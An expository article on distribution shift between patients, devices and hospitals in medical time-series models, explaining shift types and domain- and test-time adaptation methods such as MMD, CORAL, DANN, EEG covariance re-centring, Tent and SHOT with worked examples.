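# Distribution shift between patients and recording settings in medical time-series models

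## Physiological signals, and what changes between patients and recordings

Medical time series are repeated measurements of a patient's body over time, such as the electrical activity of the heart or brain, blood pressure or oxygen saturation. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (Han, Beyan and colleagues, 2026) lists screening, diagnosis, monitoring and risk assessment among their uses. Machine-learning models now do part of this work, but they often perform worse on patients, devices or hospitals that were not in their training data. The source is the patients or site that the training data came from, and the target is the patients or site where clinicians apply the model. Distribution shift is any difference between source and target in the signals, the labels or the relation between signals and labels.

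### Three kinds of recording

The standard 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) records voltage differences between fixed points on the skin as the heart beats. Six electrodes on the chest supply the leads V1 to V6, and electrodes on the arms and legs supply the other six. A heartbeat normally produces a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex as the ventricles (the main pumping chambers) activate, and a slower T wave as the ventricles recover. Doctors look for signs of a heart attack in the ST segment, which is between the QRS complex and the T wave. Many recordings last ten seconds. A typical task for a model is to detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm.

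The electroencephalogram (EEG) records brain voltages at the scalp. Its standard prediction task is sleep staging. A scorer divides the night into 30-second epochs and labels each one as wakefulness, rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, or one of the non-REM stages N1, N2 and N3 (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023, *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*). N1 is the light sleep that occurs as a person falls asleep, and N3 is the deepest stage.

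Intensive-care records are messier, with heart rate and blood pressure recorded almost continuously but laboratory values only a few times a day or not at all. The usual task is to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Much of the research uses the eICU database, which holds records from over 200,000 admissions to intensive-care units across the United States.

### Where the differences come from

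*Multi-View Contrastive Learning for Robust Domain Adaptation in Medical Time Series Analysis* (Oh and Bui, 2025) names three sources of difference: variability between patients, physiology that changes over time, and the settings in which staff collect the data.

Anatomical differences between patients are enough on their own to change an ECG. Mincholé, Zacur and colleagues (*MRI-Based Computational Torso/Biventricular Multiscale Models to Investigate the Impact of Anatomical Variability*, 2019) simulated 265 combinations of heart and torso from the scans of five healthy people. They swapped hearts between torsos, rotated them by up to 40 degrees and moved them by up to 4 cm, while keeping the pattern of electrical activation as similar as they could. The heart's position in the chest largely determined the shape of the QRS complex in V1 to V4. QRS duration depended mainly on the volume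 of heart muscle, increasing by about 0.12 ms per cubic centimetre, or about 11 ms across the study's range of 75 to 170 cm³. In another simulation, *Computational Modeling of Cardiac Electrophysiology with Human Realistic Heart–Torso Model*, rotating the heart by 10 to 30 degrees inverted the P wave in lead III. These simulations show how the heart's size and position can change an ECG, but not how often such changes occur in the clinic.

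Disease can also change an ECG by shifting the heart's position relative to the electrodes. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007) point out in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* that obstructive lung disease can leave the diaphragm so low that V3 and V4 sit above the ventricles. Those leads then record downward deflections that look like an old heart attack, even though the electrodes are in the right place.

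In an EEG, the brain's current has to cross the skull, whose thickness and conductivity vary from person to person. Whether they also vary with age is unclear, because the studies reviewed in *Variation in Reported Human Head Tissue Electrical Conductivity Values* contradict each other. Age has a much clearer effect on the brain's own activity. In *EEG Dynamics in Children Before, During and After General Anesthesia*, alpha and beta waves (the faster rhythms, roughly 8 to 30 Hz) were almost absent in anaesthetised infants but strong in older children at comparable concentrations of the anaesthetic. A model that recognises anaesthesia by its alpha waves would therefore have little signal to use in a three-month-old.

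A patient's signals also change over time, sometimes within minutes. In *Electroencephalography-demonstrated mechanisms of dexmedetomidine-mediated deepening of propofol anesthesia*, giving the sedative dexmedetomidine to 21 patients already under propofol lowered the frequency below which 95% of their EEG power lay from 16.3 to 13.1 Hz within ten minutes. In the heart, one of the two main conduction branches to the ventricles can work at some heart rates and fail at others, because it has not recovered when the next impulse arrives. This causes an intermittent bundle branch block, which appears on the ECG as a wide QRS complex. *Intermittent left bundle branch block* (Mozayan and Mugmon, 2012) shows two strips from one woman, with narrow QRS complexes at 54 beats a minute and wide ones at 63. She had been resuscitated from a cardiac arrest in between, so more than her heart rate had changed.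 Equipment changes during use too. The conductive paste under ordinary wet EEG electrodes dries out within hours, according to *Hydrogel electrodes with conductive and substrate-adhesive layers for noninvasive long-term EEG acquisition* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk*, studied a commercial ECG machine that sorts patients into four levels of risk for atrial fibrillation. They took two recordings within four minutes of each other from each of 149 patients. The risk level changed between recordings in 51% of patients, nearly always by one level. Stored recordings gave the same result when the researchers ran them through the software again, so the changes must have come from the signals. The sample is small, and patients who get two ECGs in four minutes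 may not be typical. Still, some of what looks like a difference between hospitals will be variation within one patient during a single visit.

Hospitals have more control over recording settings than over other sources of shift. Electrode position is the best-studied example. Kania, Rix and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of precordial lead displacement on ECG morphology*, mapped the chest voltages of 60 men with heart disease and estimated what each lead would have recorded if placed up to 5 cm away. The shape of the signal changed clearly beyond 2 cm, most of all in V2, while V5 and V6 changed mainly in amplitude. Errors of about that size are common. Kania and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trained technicians placed electrodes within 1 cm of the correct position in only half of the men and a fifth of the women. *Accuracy of ECG chest electrode placements by paramedics* found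 that V1 and V2 were often placed well above their correct position, which can make an ECG look like that of a heart attack.

The effect on a model's output is less clear. When Hamada and colleagues moved the chest electrodes of 30 people up or down by one rib space, jumps of two or three risk levels became more frequent. But they measured overall agreement with the standard recording using weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, and it was 0.47 both after the upward move and after repeating the standard recording 15 minutes later. With 30 people the confidence intervals are very wide, and the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of electrode position from that of the passage of time.

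Filters and sampling rates also change the recorded signal. Kligfield and colleagues explain that a conventional analogue filter that removes everything below 0.5 Hz, once common in rhythm monitors, steadies the baseline but can shift the ST segment, creating a false sign of poor blood supply. A filter that removes everything above 40 Hz makes the signal look cleaner but distorts the amplitude measurements used for diagnosis. They recommend keeping frequencies up to 150 Hz in adults, which in practice requires 500 samples a second. Of the six public databases that *Optimization of Using Multiple Machine Learning Approaches in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* describes, four use that rate, one uses 1,000 and one uses 257. A signal sampled 257 times a second cannot represent frequencies above about 128 Hz, and resampling it to 500 does not restore them. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, long a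 favourite in ECG research, contains two-channel recordings from 1975 to 1979, sampled 360 times a second.

Labels also depend on where they were made. Nikkonen and colleagues had ten scorers from seven sleep centres label the same 50 nights. Overall kappa was 0.71, and all ten scorers agreed on only 48% of epochs. The three pairs who worked at the same centre had the three highest agreements (0.78 to 0.85), while the lowest pair reached 0.58. Agreement on N1 was poor, with one scorer marking three times as much of it as another. A meta-analysis cited in *Polysomnography in Transition* (2025) put agreement on N1 at 0.24. But three scorers in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (2026) reached 0.93 overall and 0.87 on N1. So the disagreement is partly due to local habit, and a model trained on one centre's labels will learn that habit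 along with the physiology.

In intensive care, staff also decide what to measure and how often. A record contains a lactate value because someone ordered the test, often out of worry, so gaps in the record carry information about the patient and the ward's routine. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats differences in these decisions as a distribution shift in their own right, and notes that hospitals have few measurements in common.

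### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Write *x* for the signal and *y* for the label. The joint distribution P(x, y) says how often each combination occurs, and it splits in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, define the main kinds of shift by asking which of these factors differ between source and target.

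| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | ECG example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | Target patients are older, but a given tracing still means the same diagnosis |
| Label | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Atrial fibrillation is rarer, but looks the same |
| Conditional | $P(x \mid y)$ or $P(y \mid x)$ | Neither, in general | Chest electrodes sit higher, so a healthy heart gives a different tracing |

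The names for these shifts vary between papers. Lalou and colleagues call label shift "target shift". *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reserves "conditional shift" for changes in P(x | y) and uses "concept shift" for changes in P(y | x), as when a new guideline redefines a disease.

The definitions overlap more than the table suggests, because a change in P(y) alone also changes what a signal implies. By Bayes' rule, under pure label shift,

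$$P_t(y \mid x) \propto P_s(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_t(y)}{P_s(y)}$$

where *s* stands for source and *t* for target. Suppose a detector of atrial fibrillation raises an alarm for 90% of patients who have it and 5% of those who do not. On a cardiology ward where 20% have it, 1,000 patients produce 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% of alarms are right. In a screening programme where 2% have it, the same detector produces 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, and 27% are right. Nothing about the disease or the recording has changed. It makes sense, then, to speak of conditional shift only where neither P(y | x) nor P(x | y) holds still.

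Moving a model between hospitals usually causes more than one of the shifts in the table. For example, a model might be trained to detect heart attacks on ECGs from a cardiology outpatient clinic, then used by another hospital on ECGs sent in by ambulance crews. The ambulance patients may be older, with more lung disease, which changes P(x). A much larger share of them are having a heart attack, which changes P(y). And if the crews tend to place the V1 and V2 electrodes too high, some healthy hearts will produce tracings that indicated a heart attack in the clinic, which changes both P(x|y) and P(y|x). *ADAPTOOD* (Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model trained on young adults is used on elderly patients recorded with a different device.

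The China Physiological Signal Challenge released two sets of 12-lead ECGs, both at 500 samples a second and both with about 53% men. *Automatic Detection for Multi-Labeled Cardiac Arrhythmia Based on Frame Blocking Preprocessing* reports 918 normal recordings and 1,857 with right bundle branch block in the larger set, and 4 and 1 in the smaller. Some of this large apparent label shift may come only from naming, since *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* notes that databases in this collection use different sets of diagnostic classes, some of them equivalent. If so, that part is a conditional shift, because the same tracing has a different label in each set.

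The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Reweighting the classes can correct a pure label shift, but alignment, which makes source and target data look alike inside the model, does not by itself restore the right class proportions. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) adds that a change in P(y | x) can come from a changed mechanism, a hidden common cause or a biased selection of patients, all of which have the same statistical signature. Identifying the shift is harder still when the target recordings are unlabelled, because they directly show only P(x).

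### Scores, and clinical reliability

To measure these effects, researchers first have to decide how to divide the data. In a patient-disjoint split, no patient appears in both the training set and the test set. Any split of the 45,152 ECGs in *Higher-dimensional embedding of time-series data for machine learning* (2026) is patient-disjoint, because each ECG comes from a different person. But seven hours of sleep yield about 840 epochs from one person, and a random split of those epochs puts data from the same person, electrodes and scorer in both sets, so the model can score well by recognising the person.

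The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores. Macro-F1 suits tasks with several classes. For each class, F1 combines sensitivity (the share of true cases found) with precision (the share of positive calls that are right):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

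Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. In the nights that Nikkonen and colleagues studied, N1 made up 6.8% of epochs and N2 made up 43.4%. A model that labelled every N1 epoch as N2 and made no other mistakes would have an accuracy of 93% but a macro-F1 of 0.79.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients given a 30% risk, for example, about 30% should have the event. Neither AUROC nor macro-F1 measures calibration. The atrial fibrillation detector above has an AUROC of 0.925 both on the ward and in the screening programme, because each class looks the same in both places. If it assigns a probability of 82% to every alarm, that probability is correct on the ward but three times the observed frequency in screening.

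To be clinically reliable, a model therefore needs a high average score, and its sensitivity, false-alarm rate (the share of people without the condition for whom it raises an alarm) and calibration must stay stable across patients and sites. A model with 90% sensitivity at each of two hospitals has the same average sensitivity as one with 99% at the first and 81% at the second, but the latter model misses almost twice as many cases at the second hospital.

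## How alignment and test-time adaptation methods work

The most direct remedy for a model that performs badly at a new hospital is to label recordings there and retrain the model on them. Labelling takes expert time, so many researchers have looked for methods that need only unlabelled recordings from the new hospital. In unsupervised domain adaptation, they train a model on labelled data from the original setting (the source) and unlabelled data from the new one (the target) together. In test-time adaptation, they adjust a trained model during use, usually without the source data, which privacy rules may prevent a hospital from sharing.

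### A classification loss plus an alignment loss

Ragab, Eldele and colleagues (2022), in *ADATIME*, describe the design that most unsupervised domain adaptation methods share. A feature extractor $f$ converts a signal $x$, such as 30 seconds of EEG, into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$, its features. A classifier $h$ converts the features into a probability for each class. Both are neural networks, and training adjusts them together to minimise

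$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The classification loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the source recordings, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. For a single recording, $-\log p$ is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.3 if it is 10%. Target recordings have no labels, so this term excludes them. The alignment loss measures how much the source features differ from the target features, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the difference between source and target features.

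Ragab and colleagues assume covariate shift, so that a given signal has the same meaning in source and target. That alone does not make alignment safe, because the feature extractor may discard the part of the signal on which the diagnosis depends. Lalou and colleagues give a condition on the features themselves, under the name "subspace shift". There must be some features φ(x) for which

$$P_s(\phi(x)) = P_t(\phi(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad P_s(y \mid \phi(x)) = P_t(y \mid \phi(x))$$

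If the target hospital's amplifier has a different gain and nothing else has changed, features that do not depend on overall amplitude satisfy both equations. They are good enough for diagnosis if amplitude carries no information about the disease. But an alignment loss can test only the left-hand equation, because the right-hand one involves target labels, so anyone who uses these methods has to assume that the right-hand equation holds.

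### Matching statistics: MMD and CORAL

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average of some function of the features in source and target, using whichever function makes the two averages differ most. In the notation used here, the definition in *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) is

$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{\|u\| \le 1} \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_s[u(z)] - \mathbb{E}_t[u(z)]\,\bigr|$$

where the limit on the size of the function *u* keeps the difference finite. Nobody has to search for *u*, because the answer has an exact form in terms of a kernel *k*, a function that scores how similar two sets of features are:

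$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_s, z_s') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z_t, z_t') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_s, z_t)$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity between two source recordings, plus the average similarity between two target recordings, minus twice the average similarity between a source recording and a target recording. *Deep Subdomain Adaptation Network for Image Classification* (2021) explains that, in practice, each of these averages is estimated from pairs of recordings in the sample.

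The kernel determines which differences between distributions MMD can detect. Suppose a feature has the values −1 and 1 in two source recordings and 0 in both of two target recordings. With the linear kernel $k(a,b) = ab$, all three averages are zero, so MMD is zero even though the two sets differ, because a linear kernel compares only the means. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(a-b)^2)$ gives 0.51 + 1 − 0.74 = 0.77. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Transferability in Deep Learning* attributes the limited power of Deep Domain Confusion, a method from 2014, to its use of a linear kernel on a single layer of the network.

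Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, added an MMD loss, computed with several kernels, to the training of an eight-layer image network. They froze the first three layers, fine-tuned the next two and applied the MMD loss to the last three. They reasoned that early layers learn general features, while late layers learn features specific to the training data. Comparing every pair of examples takes time that grows with the square of the number of examples, so they estimated MMD from groups of four (two source, two target), which takes time that grows linearly.

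MMD in this form does not distinguish between classes. Moving the target's N2 epochs closer to the source's N3 epochs can lower it as much as moving them closer to the source's N2 epochs. *Deep Subdomain Adaptation Network for Image Classification* therefore computes a local MMD within each class. Since the target has no labels, such methods have to use the model's own predictions (pseudo-labels) instead.

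A version for time series from 2026 shows how this works. Ott and Mutschler (2026), in *CPDA*, let each target recording count towards every class in proportion to its predicted probability. An epoch that the model rates 70% N2 and 30% N1 counts 0.7 in the comparison of N2 epochs and 0.3 in the comparison of N1 epochs. The total is

$$D^2 = \sum_{c} \hat{\pi}_t(c)\,\text{MMD}_c^2$$

where $\hat{\pi}_t(c)$ is the average predicted probability of class *c* in the target. A class that the model predicts in 2% of the target therefore gets 2% of the weight, and a bad mismatch in a rare class costs little. Wrong predictions also feed back into the alignment. If the model takes N1 for N2, training will pull the target's N1 epochs towards the source's N2 epochs.

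Ott and Mutschler also change what the kernel compares. Most methods treat the features as an unordered list, and averaging them over time gives the same result for a window and its time-reversed copy. *CPDA* keeps the features in sequence, includes the time of each and its change since the previous step, and adds their frequency content and a summary of the order in which changes occur. This is sensible for a signal such as a seizure, in which the order of events matters.

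Correlation alignment, or CORAL, compares less than MMD with a Gaussian kernel does, and is much easier to compute. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, match only the covariances of the features, meaning how strongly each pair of features varies together. They scale every feature to zero mean and unit variance, then transform the source features $D_S$:

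$$D_S^{*} = D_S\,C_S^{-1/2}\,C_T^{1/2}$$

Here $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the source and target covariance matrices. Multiplying by $C_S^{-1/2}$ removes the correlations between source features (whitening), and multiplying by $C_T^{1/2}$ adds those of the target (re-colouring). If the heights of the QRS complex in V5 and V6 have a correlation of 0.9 in the source and 0.5 in the target, the transformed source features have a correlation of 0.5. Sun and colleagues add the identity matrix to both covariances to keep the calculation stable, which makes the match approximate. They then train an ordinary classifier on the transformed source features and their labels, and apply it to the unchanged target features.

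Lalou and colleagues class CORAL as a mapping method, meant for conditional shift. It assumes that a linear transformation maps the source features of each class onto the target features of the same class. Covariances alone cannot identify that transformation, because inserting any rotation between the whitening and re-colouring steps gives the same final covariance as using no rotation, which is what CORAL does.

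*Deep CORAL* (2016) turns the same idea into an alignment loss for a neural network with *d* features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

The double bars with the subscript *F* stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so the loss adds up the squared differences between the two matrices. A network could reduce this loss to zero by giving every recording the same features, which would make classification impossible. Sun and colleagues rely on the classification loss to prevent this, and set λ so that the two losses are about equal at the end of training. In one of their image experiments, training without the alignment loss left source and target covariances at least 100 times further apart than training with it. They note that MMD with a quadratic kernel is very similar to CORAL.

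### Adversarial alignment: DANN and CDAN

With MMD and CORAL, the researcher chooses in advance which statistics to compare, whereas in adversarial alignment a second network learns what to compare. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which has a feature extractor, a label classifier and a domain classifier. The domain classifier predicts from a recording's features whether the recording came from the source or the target. If it cannot do better than chance, it has found no difference between the two sets of features.

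One step of training goes as follows:

1. The feature extractor computes features for source and target recordings.
2. The label classifier predicts the diagnosis for the source recordings, and the domain classifier predicts the origin of all of them.
3. Both classifiers change their parameters to reduce their own errors.
4. The feature extractor changes its parameters to reduce the error of the label classifier and increase the error of the domain classifier.

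For the parameters $\theta_f$ of the feature extractor, with learning rate μ, the last step is

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the loss on the diagnosis and $\mathcal{L}_d$ the loss on the origin. Everything except the minus sign in front of λ is ordinary training. Ganin and colleagues produce that sign with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) by −1. Standard software can then train the whole system as if it were a single network. After training, the domain classifier is no longer needed.

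Suppose recordings from the target hospital contain more interference from the mains supply, and one feature tracks it. The domain classifier will learn to use that feature, and the reversed gradient will then weaken it. If the interference is unrelated to the diagnosis, this does not harm the label classifier. However, the reversed gradient can also weaken features of the disease itself when the disease is more common at one hospital.

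Ganin and colleagues first tested DANN on artificial data, two interlocking crescents of points with one class in each. The unlabelled target data were the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units misclassified part of the target, while a DANN of the same size classified every point in source and target correctly. By contrast, a half-turn about their common centre would lay each crescent exactly over the other. The domain classifier could then do no better than chance from the start, and a classifier trained on the source would get every target label wrong.

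The error rate ε of a domain classifier also serves as a measure of the remaining difference, the proxy A-distance:

$$\hat{d}_A = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

The proxy A-distance is 2 when the domain classifier is always right and 0 when it is right half the time. A low value can mean that the domains are similar or that the classifier is too weak to detect how they differ.

Like plain MMD, DANN ignores classes. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) to address this. Its domain classifier receives every feature multiplied by every predicted class probability. If a feature has the value 4 and the model predicts atrial fibrillation with 90% probability, the domain classifier receives 3.6 for atrial fibrillation and 0.4 for its absence. When the predictions are certain and correct, averaging these products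 over many recordings gives the mean of each feature within each class, scaled by how common the class is. If the probabilities were simply appended to the features, averaging would give only the overall mean of each feature and each probability. This simpler version was unsuccessful in the paper's experiments.

The products are numerous. With 128 features and five sleep stages there are 640, and beyond 4,096 Long and colleagues replace them with a random projection that approximately preserves similarities. They also offer a version that gives uncertain predictions less weight:

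$$w = 1 + e^{-H}$$

*H* is the entropy of the prediction, which is zero when the model is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. With five classes, the weight ranges from 2 for a certain prediction to 1.2 for a completely uncertain one. Recordings with the most uncertain predictions therefore keep 60% of the maximum weight, while an incorrect prediction made with certainty gets the full weight.

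It is disputed whether conditioning the domain classifier on class probabilities adds anything in principle. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that CDAN and DANN have the same objective if the label classifier is the same for source and target and the domain classifier can represent any function. This is because the class probabilities are a function of the features, so a flexible enough domain classifier could compute them from the features. Real domain classifiers are limited, and on photographs of office objects CDAN had an average accuracy of 86.6%, against 82.2% for DANN. Conditioning probably helps by making the class structure easier for a finite network to use.

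### Re-centring EEG covariance matrices

In EEG there is some physics to go on. Brain currents reach the electrodes as an approximately linear mixture, so Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024), in *SPDIM*, write the recording from patient *j* as

$$x = A_j\,s$$

where *s* is the activity of sources in the brain and $A_j$ is a matrix that differs between patients and sessions. Skull thickness and electrode position are two obvious reasons for such differences. The covariance matrix *C* of an epoch has the variance of each channel on its diagonal and the covariances between channels elsewhere. Under this model it equals $A_j E A_j^{\top}$, where *E* is the covariance of the sources. *E* contains the information about the class, and $A_j$ is the nuisance that an alignment method should remove.

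The method measures the distance between two covariance matrices as

$$\delta(C_1, C_2) = \bigl\lVert \log\bigl(C_1^{-1/2}\,C_2\,C_1^{-1/2}\bigr) \bigr\rVert_F$$

With a single channel this reduces to the absolute logarithm of the ratio of the variances, so a change from 1 to 2 is as large as a change from 10 to 20. With several channels, the distance stays the same when both matrices go through the same linear mixing. This is Riemannian geometry, the geometry of curved spaces, and it has its own kind of average. The Riemannian mean $\bar{C}_j$ of a patient's matrices is the matrix with the smallest average squared distance to them. Re-centring transforms each matrix of that patient by

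$$\tilde{C} = \bar{C}_j^{-1/2}\,C\,\bar{C}_j^{-1/2}$$

Afterwards the mean for every patient is the identity matrix. The classifier works on the logarithms of the re-centred matrices.

Take two patients, two channels and one epoch each of wakefulness and sleep, in arbitrary units:

| | Awake | Asleep | Riemannian mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | $\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$ |
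| Patient B | $\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 3.5 \\ 3.5 & 6.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 6.5 \\ 6.5 & 18.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$ |

In patient A, channel 1 has the larger variance during wakefulness and channel 2 during sleep. A classifier that learned this rule would label both of patient B's epochs as sleep, because channel 2 has the larger variance in both. To re-centre patient B, take the inverse square root of the mean,

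$$\bar{C}_B^{-1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiply each of patient B's matrices by it on both sides. For patient A the corresponding step divides everything by 4. Both patients end up with the same two matrices:

$$\text{awake: } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{asleep: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rule from patient A now works for patient B, and nobody needed to know which of patient B's epochs was which.

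The match is exact because the numbers satisfy the method's assumptions. Li and colleagues show that re-centring removes differences in $A_j$ if each $A_j$ combines a stretching that may differ between patients with a rotation that is the same for all of them. Swapped electrodes break this assumption. If a technician swaps patient A's two electrodes, the variances swap too, and re-centring doesn't correct this, so wakefulness looks like sleep. CORAL has the same ambiguity. Sun and colleagues advise against whitening both source and target because the two may occupy different subspaces. Re-centring does something close to that for every patient, but the shared rotation justifies it for EEG.

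Re-centring also assumes that the classes occur in the same proportions in every patient, since the mean otherwise shifts towards the more common class. To allow for differing proportions, *SPDIM* applies one further matrix to all the data from a target patient or session after re-centring. It chooses that matrix so that individual predictions are confident while the average prediction is spread across the classes. The rest of the model does not change, so few parameters need to be fitted from unlabelled data.

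### Adapting a finished model: AdaBN, Tent, SHOT and T3A

Re-centring needs no source data once the model is in use, and the test-time methods share that property. The simplest of them, adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN), comes from *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016). Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each feature and then rescale it:

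$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$$

During training, the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current batch of recordings, and the network learns the scale γ and shift β. In normal use, μ and σ come from the whole training set. AdaBN replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the target data and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning for Fault Diagnosis* (2019) applies AdaBN to sensor data from machines.

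Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the source data, and an amplifier at the target site doubles every value. A recording that would have given 12, one standard deviation above the mean, now gives 24. Normalizing with the source statistics places this value seven standard deviations above the mean, while normalizing with the target statistics (a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4) returns it to one.

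According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), AdaBN assumes that a network's weights hold knowledge of the task and its normalisation statistics hold knowledge of the domain. This assumption is plausible when recordings differ in gain, but much less so when a disease looks different in children. AdaBN also treats each feature separately, so unlike CORAL, it cannot correct a change in the correlations between features. Networks that use layer normalisation compute the mean and standard deviation afresh within each recording, so they have no stored statistics for AdaBN to replace. The survey also describes AutoDIAL, a variant in which the network learns during training how far to mix the source and target statistics.

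More recent test-time methods also use the model's own predictions. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) describes three of them in a common notation and applies them to foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many unlabelled recordings.

Tent, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes predictions more confident. For each batch of target recordings it computes the average entropy of the predictions,

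$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class *k*, and takes a step to reduce it. It changes only the scale and offset of the normalisation layers (γ and β). With two classes, a prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67 and one of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33, so moving from the one to the other reduces the loss.

Tent's entropy loss falls by the same amount whether the favoured class is right or wrong. Tent therefore depends on the source model already being right about most target recordings, so that learning from confident predictions also improves the uncertain ones. The entropy also falls to zero if the model assigns every recording to one class with complete confidence. Updating only the scale and shift parameters, γ and β, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Tent can also worsen calibration, because it pushes probabilities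 towards 0 and 1 without checking them against outcomes.

SHOT (short for source hypothesis transfer), which Liang and colleagues published in 2020, adds a safeguard against that collapse. It keeps the classifier fixed and retrains the feature extractor on the target data, with a loss of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SHOT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}$$

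The entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ is the same as in Tent. The diversity term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sum_{k} \hat{p}_k \log \hat{p}_k$$

where $\hat{p}_k$ is the average predicted probability of class *k* over all target recordings. Suppose there are two recordings and two classes. If the model gives both recordings a 99% probability of the same class, the diversity term is −0.06. If it gives each recording a 99% probability of a different class, the term is −0.69, which is lower and therefore better. The entropy term is the same in both cases.

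For the pseudo-label term, SHOT uses the current predictions to compute typical features for each class, then gives each target recording the label of the class whose typical features are closest. It trains the feature extractor to reproduce those labels, with β as the weight on this term. This corrects some isolated errors, because a misclassified recording may still have features similar to those of other recordings in its true class.

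The diversity term is lowest when the average prediction is the same for every class. With five sleep stages that means 20% each, far more than the true share of N1. The other two terms work against an even split if the classes are well separated. Where classes overlap, as N1 does with its neighbours, SHOT can reduce its loss by labelling epochs from other stages as N1. The rule for choosing the extra matrix in *SPDIM* also favours an average prediction spread across the classes.

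T3A (test-time template adjuster), which Iwasawa and Matsuo introduced in 2021, involves no training at all during use. It keeps the feature extractor fixed and represents each class by a template $c_k$, starting from the source classifier's weights for that class. When the model assigns a target recording to a class with low entropy, T3A adds the features of that recording to the class's support set, and the template becomes the average of the set. The prediction for a new recording with features *z* is

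$$p(y = k \mid z) \propto \exp\bigl(z^{\top} c_k\bigr)$$

Suppose the templates are (1, 0) for atrial fibrillation and (0, 1) for normal rhythm. A recording with features (0.6, 0.65) scores 0.6 for atrial fibrillation and 0.65 for normal rhythm, so the model classifies it as normal. Now suppose the model had already assigned an earlier recording from the same hospital, with features (0.9, 0.5), to atrial fibrillation. The atrial fibrillation template moves to the average of (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.5), which is (0.95, 0.25). The later recording now scores 0.73 for atrial fibrillation and 0.65 for normal rhythm, so the model classifies it as atrial fibrillation. If the earlier recording was actually normal, the update has made the model worse. A class that never appears in the target data keeps its original template, which is an advantage over SHOT for rare conditions.

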